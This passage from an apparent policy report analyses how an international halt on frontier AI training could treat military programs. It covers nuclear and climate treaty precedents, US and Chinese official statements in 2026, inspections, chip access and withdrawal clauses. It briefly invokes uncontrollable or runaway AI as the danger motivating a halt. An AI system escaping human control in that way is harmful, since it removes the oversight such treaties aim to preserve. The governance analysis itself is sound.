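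The long delay is little reason to expect a similar delay under an AI halt. Nuclear submarines take decades and many billions of dollars to develop, so few countries wanted the exemption, but countries that already own AI data centers could use an AI exemption almost at once.

### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1960s many engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas. The United States carried out 27 tests for such purposes, and the Soviet Union set off more than 120 peaceful explosions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised members without nuclear weapons the benefits of this technology, but only the nuclear powers could detonate the devices.

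India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied on the condition that India use it only for peaceful purposes. India argued that it had kept its promise. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the work, said that the device had been a bomb. Foreign scientists could estimate the size of the explosion from its seismic waves, but they could not tell from them what India intended to do with the technology.

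The nuclear powers closed the exemption in stages. The 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty did not cover peaceful explosions, so either side could have tested larger weapons under a peaceful label. To prevent this, the American and Soviet governments signed another treaty in 1976 that applied the same limit to individual peaceful explosions. Supplier countries also tightened their nuclear export rules after India's test. The 1996 comprehensive test ban prohibited all nuclear explosions, after China dropped its demand for a peaceful exception, but it came 22 years after India's test and is still not in force. India tested weapons openly in 1998.

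### Military emissions in the climate treaties

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol limited greenhouse gas emissions from industrialized countries. At the Pentagon's urging, American negotiators secured an exclusion for emissions from multilateral military operations under the UN Charter. Countries also left fuel for international flights and shipping out of their national totals, which excluded more emissions from military travel. Fuel that armed forces burned at home still counted. The United States never ratified the protocol.

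The Paris Agreement of 2015 did not repeat the automatic exclusion, but it does not require countries to report military emissions separately, and many provide incomplete figures or none. The exemption has therefore ended formally more than in practice. The British group Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory estimated in 2022 that armed forces cause about 5.5 percent of the world's emissions. There is little sign that civilian polluters have relabeled their emissions as military to avoid the rules.

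Climate treaties can prevent most of the damage from greenhouse gases without covering armies, because the gases do harm in proportion to their quantity and 94.5 percent of emissions come from other sources. Supporters of a commercial-only halt could cite this as a precedent, but if the main danger is a single uncontrollable AI system, stopping 94.5 percent of training might not reduce that danger at all.

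### When an exemption would do little harm

A small quota of chips, such as 1,000 H100-equivalents, would make an exemption much safer. The treaty would have to forbid governments from pooling their quotas, since 50 countries with 1,000 each could together perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 23 days. To keep the same ability out of reach as training methods improved, it would also have to cut the quota from 1,000 to about 111 after two years if they improved threefold a year, or to 10 at Epoch AI's rate of tenfold a year.

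Exempt programs would also progress more slowly without company models. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, while GPT-4.5 scored only 137 despite a better pretraining result. A ministry that obtained a company's pretrained model could therefore make it much more capable through reinforcement learning, without paying for pretraining, the most expensive stage. If companies could not share their models, the ministry would have to train its own or start from an open one, which might set it back by months.

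Keeping company engineers out of exempt programs could delay those programs for longer, because the best training methods are often secret. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and told METR it wanted to remove information that could "accelerate other AI developers". But a government could hire engineers directly or order companies to hand over their methods, so this condition would be hard to enforce without inspectors.

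Negotiators could also limit exempt programs to the MIRI draft's list of approved training techniques. That would stop the programs from using new discoveries in training, but they could still make discoveries in small experiments.

All of these limits require other states to check an exempt program's chips, models and methods. A government that accepted these checks would lose most of the secrecy that made the exemption attractive.

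## Whether states would join

Neither the United States nor China has offered to join a training halt, so forecasts of the terms they would accept have to rely on what their officials have said about slowing AI and on the limits they have accepted before.

### What American officials have said

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training models more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (Demarest, 2023) reported that John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, answered "No" to the proposed pause.

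In September 2026, after Amodei called for slower AI development and the heads of several rival companies agreed with him, the Pentagon again opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would let America's adversaries gain ground. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink called AI a race the United States cannot lose, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. A week later, the Pentagon's top AI officer said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", as Graham reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026).

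These are arguments against a unilateral halt. They don't show whether the Pentagon would accept a limit that also bound China and that American inspectors could check. They also weigh against a commercial-only halt, which could cut off the Pentagon's supply of better models while a Chinese state program lawfully continued.

President Trump shares the Pentagon's view and considers fears of uncontrolled AI unfounded. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies can regulate themselves (Qi, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports talks with China but warned that the talks must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

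Kratsios's objection would apply to any halt with a strong international inspectorate, whichever programs it covered. The administration might object less to the MIRI draft than to most proposals, since the draft gives the United States a veto over the technical body's decisions, though China would have the same veto.

Congress is more divided. Senator Richard Blumenthal made the remark most relevant to state programs when he said that a runaway AI that breaks into websites is as much a danger at the Pentagon as anywhere else. He also accused the department of avoiding its responsibility to assess such risks. Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, asked for immediate new AI legislation. Sanders and Casar went further with their bill to ban superintelligence.

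The United States could ratify a formal treaty only if two thirds of the senators present voted for it. In 1997 the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26, although the treaty opened American military sites to foreign inspectors. Two years later it rejected the comprehensive nuclear test ban by 51 to 48, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could detect small secret tests. Senators with similar doubts about detecting secret data centers could block a treaty to halt AI training even if a president signed it.

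### Negotiating from a lead

Some American policy hawks want an agreement with China, but only after the United States has moved further ahead, according to Mahmood's (2026) opinion column *The AI accord leaves weapons out*. American companies are six to twelve months ahead by some estimates, and the hawks would extend that lead to as much as two years by closing loopholes in export controls. They expect China would then accept an unfavorable deal to avoid a worse one later.

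The plan would take longer than it may appear. Finke puts the current gap at about seven months, so the United States would have to gain another 17. If Chinese developers advanced at a fraction *r* of a steady American pace, the wait would be:

17 / (1 − *r*) months

Even if Chinese progress stopped, the wait would be 17 months. If China progressed at half the American pace, it would be 34 months. American companies would keep training frontier models the whole time, so the plan makes little sense to anyone who expects those models to become uncontrollable in that time.

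Mahmood also doubts that a large lead helps negotiations, arguing that past arms control worked between equals or when the weaker side decided it could not win. SALT II, START and New START, for example, set identical caps on American and Soviet or Russian nuclear forces.

States with a military advantage have sometimes accepted limits on their weapons. In 1963 the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, yet both accepted a test ban that restricted their weapons development. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. Neither treaty ended the stronger side's overall advantage, but an AI halt might. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would cede the American lead in AI.

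A military exemption could preserve some of that lead, because the American armed forces could keep training better models while Chinese companies paused. That might make a halt more attractive to the United States, but it would give China a reason to refuse.

### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

Chinese officials speak more favorably about cooperation, though mostly in general terms. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries had agreed to hold government talks on AI and needed to work together to improve AI governance, according to the Chinese government website gov.cn. In Washington that September, Xi said AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Mahmood writes that China's spy chief has called AI a serious threat to Communist Party rule, which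 gives Beijing its own reason to want limits.

China has been more cautious about limits on its armed forces. In 2018 it told a UN meeting that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It also defined such weapons so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. In 2021 it urged states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. But at a summit in Spain in February 2026, China and the United States did not join the 35 of 85 countries that endorsed principles for military AI.

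Chinese commentators are suspicious of American proposals to slow down. Qi, in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who think that Amodei and his opponents in Washington both want to contain China and preserve American dominance. If Beijing takes this view, it will see a limit that covers only companies as an attempt to lock in America's lead while the American military continues to develop AI.

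In June 2026 Anthropic called for leading laboratories in several countries to slow or pause together, under the same conditions and with verification. Five researchers at Fudan University examined the proposal in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) and noted that Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing days before making it. They also thought that Anthropic's work for American intelligence weakened its case, citing a Financial Times report that the company had sent six engineers to help the NSA use its Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations.

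The Fudan researchers doubt that any state will voluntarily restrict its capabilities, and they expect state research to remain hard to monitor. They also point to the Pentagon's agreements with eight companies as a sign that leading AI work is moving into classified settings. In their view, a treaty that bound American companies but exempted the Pentagon would offer China very little.

Other Chinese scholars prefer smaller steps. One, quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina, calls a sweeping US-China framework "unrealistic" and suggests joint exercises, technical exchanges on safety testing and a channel for reporting AI incidents. She worries that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. A speaker named Teng told China Daily that limited cooperation on shared dangers was "responsible self-protection". Teng's examples included cybercrime and model safety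 testing but not limits on what armies develop.

### The agreements of 2026

Earlier contacts had produced little. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the delegations were mismatched, with the Americans sending technical experts and the Chinese including political and foreign policy officials. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 this was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Geneva talks had lapsed when the American administration changed.

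Trump and Xi went slightly further when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

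The fact sheet does not define "incident". Before the summit, American negotiators proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security, which could include a failure in a military system. A channel only helps governments talk after something has gone wrong. It does not require either country to declare its chips, admit inspectors or stop a training run.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

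One of Bessent's two descriptions covers any military decision, while the other covers only major actions. The report mentions "other safeguards" without listing them, and includes no agreed text or verification method. It also does not say whether a human must approve each strike or only the start of an operation.

The Shenzhen understanding limits how armed forces use AI but does not cover training. Either military could train a model of any size and still comply, as long as a person took part in the decisions. Bessent said the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement, and that American companies needed to stay ahead.

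### Two predictions about who would sign

One prediction is that states will sign a halt only if it exempts their armed forces. Recent AI law supports this, since the EU and the Council of Europe left defense out of their rules. The White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies follows a similar pattern. Mahmood reports that it proposes internal controls and outside audits, but does not regulate autonomous weapons or legally compel anyone to act.

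The opposite prediction is that neither rival will stop its companies from training AI while the other's military continues. The Pentagon's remark about unilateral disarmament supports this, as does Johnson's fear of losing ground to China. The Fudan researchers' suspicion of secret state work suggests that Beijing would have the same worry. American and Soviet negotiators insisted on equal caps for their nuclear forces and never tried to restrict weapons companies while leaving their militaries unrestricted.

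The two predictions can both be true, because a government may want freedom for its own army and restraint from its rival's. They would then rule out different designs:

| Design | If states insist on freedom for their own armed forces | If states insist on restraining the rival's armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial-only halt | Could sign | Would refuse |
| All-inclusive halt | Would refuse | Could sign, if they trusted the inspections |
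| Halt with permitted state uses | Could sign if armies kept the uses they valued most | Could sign if no army could train frontier models |

Only the last design might satisfy both demands, and only if armies care more about using existing models than about training new ones. They probably do for now, since no army is known to have a frontier model of its own, but an army that expected to build one soon would care more about training.

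The Shenzhen understanding and China's 2018 position are also evidence against the compromise. In both, governments accepted limits on the use of military AI but kept their freedom to develop it. A halt with permitted uses would require the reverse. Governments give up little when they make promises about use, because nobody can easily check them, whereas a limit on training would require inspectors.

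Governments have accepted limits on military development when they feared the result enough. The nuclear test bans restricted the main nuclear powers' own weapons programs, and the Chemical Weapons Convention brought inspectors into defense laboratories. Neither the United States nor China yet treats frontier training as dangerous enough to justify such limits, so probably neither would sign any of the three designs today. If a serious accident changed their minds, the second prediction looks more reliable, because a government that feared AI would have little reason to let its rival's military keep building it.

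### What smaller states would gain or lose

The United States and China could not sustain a halt alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next closest country would catch up within a couple of years unless the two enforced the halt worldwide. They expect nearly all states to follow if the two countries lead, with economic sanctions against those that refuse.

A halt that covered only commercial training would give most countries a legal right they could not use. Portugal, for example, would be allowed to train a military frontier model but has neither the chips nor a plausible reason to try. The American and Chinese militaries, meanwhile, could move further ahead of everyone else. Countries with promising AI companies would have to restrain them and still face the danger from the two largest military programs.

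An all-inclusive halt would protect smaller states from that danger, but under the MIRI draft's limits, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates could no longer train public models as large as the ones they have already built. Their armed forces would lose less, because they could keep running models that anyone can download. The permitted-uses design would suit these states about as well if every member had the same list of uses, but much worse if the United States and China could approve exceptions for each other.

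The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how states react to unequal rules. It let five countries keep nuclear weapons and in return promised the others peaceful nuclear technology and eventual disarmament. Almost every country joined, but India refused, calling the treaty discriminatory. Frustration over slow disarmament led to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 95 states have signed, none of them nuclear-armed.

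A few smaller states would have bargaining power. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory they use. Scher and colleagues would let countries like these join the United States and China on the ruling council. These countries could refuse to cooperate unless the halt also covered the great powers' military programs.

### Phased coverage

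A treaty could start with the programs that are easiest to cover and add the others on fixed dates. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave developing countries ten extra years to meet many of its requirements. Nearly every country joined, and production of the chemicals fell sharply.

An AI halt could be phased in, binding companies first and militaries a year or two later. That order is dangerous because a military site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP about 30 times in a year, so it could finish training the forbidden models before the limit applied to it. The exemption might also never end, like the one for underground nuclear tests in the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty.

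It would be safer to apply the limit to everyone on the first day and phase in the inspections. Armies would immediately declare how many chips they had and promise not to train frontier models. Inspectors would start with commercial data centers, then visit ordinary military ones, and reach the most secret sites last. Rivals would rely on satellites and informants in the meantime, so the early months would require some trust. Even then, a secret training run would be a breach, and anyone who discovered it could act on it.

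Washington and Beijing could begin with a more limited agreement. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes that they agree on how to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. The consultant Paul Triolo expected the September talks to settle only basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. A treaty limiting frontier models would also need that definition.

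### Reciprocal inspections

Governments are more willing to open military sites when their rivals do the same. Under New START, which expired in 2026, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. An AI halt could likewise give American and Chinese inspectors an equal number of visits, with the same instruments and the same rules about what the host may conceal.

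Equal numbers of visits would demand more of China than of the United States. The United States has far more AI chips, so 18 visits would cover a smaller share of them. China would give up more secrecy, because it has never opened its nuclear forces to the kind of inspections that Moscow and Washington accepted. China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan, so an unrelated dispute could also stop AI inspections.

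States could test verification methods before agreeing to any treaty. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured one explosion at each. Their governments wanted to settle a dispute over measurement that had delayed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The United States and China could each choose one military data center and let the other's engineers test whether their instruments could distinguish training from inference. Neither would have to reveal its most secret site, and both would learn whether the methods worked outside a laboratory.

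### Access to chips

Members could also receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, as Scher and colleagues suggest. Only countries that joined and accepted inspections could buy advanced chips. The offer would be most useful to countries that have no chip industry and mainly want to run existing models.

It is less clear that chips would persuade China. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the best chip China could buy under license, and that Chinese buyers had placed few orders because they were trying to develop their own chips. A government determined to become self-sufficient may not give up military secrecy for imports that Washington could cut off again.

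American policy is also moving the other way. That same week, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions, including on foreign data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. Selling China more chips would undo the two-year-lead strategy and shorten China's breakout time if it left the treaty. The chips would therefore have to stay in declared buildings, in small groups connected by slow links, which would make them less attractive to an army.

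### Withdrawal rights

A state may join more readily if it knows it can leave. In July 2026, Finke recommended four months' notice for withdrawal, based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data center to house them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale frontier data center takes 12 months, but the fastest completed frontier facility took about four. If members had to give more notice than that, they might still be bound when the outsider began training. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in an earlier study of 86 international agreements.

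The recommendation assumes that construction does not get faster and that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing. Good chip accounting would weaken the second assumption. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

Construction time matters much less if the withdrawing member already has a data center running. An army with 100,000 H100-equivalents could give notice, prepare for four months and complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP twelve days after its obligations ended. The twelve-month notice period in MIRI's proposal would give other states longer to dissuade the withdrawing member or prepare a response, but it would also bind members for longer if the threat came from outside the agreement.

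Negotiators could use both periods, letting members leave after four months if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was preparing a forbidden run, and after twelve months for any other reason. They could also copy the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships and ended for every member once one of them withdrew. Japan gave the required two years' notice in 1934, so its rivals knew when they would be free to build too. A similar rule for AI would reassure an army that it would never be bound while its main rival was free, but would also let one government end the halt for everyone.

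Armed forces would probably resist any rule that stopped their state from leaving a halt treaty during a war. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has such a rule, which keeps a state that tries to withdraw during a war bound until the conflict ends. Without a similar rule, a halt could fail in wartime, when governments would be most tempted to train a new military model.

A departing member should not be able to keep everything it gained by joining. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later, using plutonium from a reactor it had operated as a member. An AI halt could require a country that leaves to return the chips it bought under the agreement or keep them under inspection. But an army could refuse unless a foreign party was able to switch its chips off, and armed forces would be reluctant to accept that.
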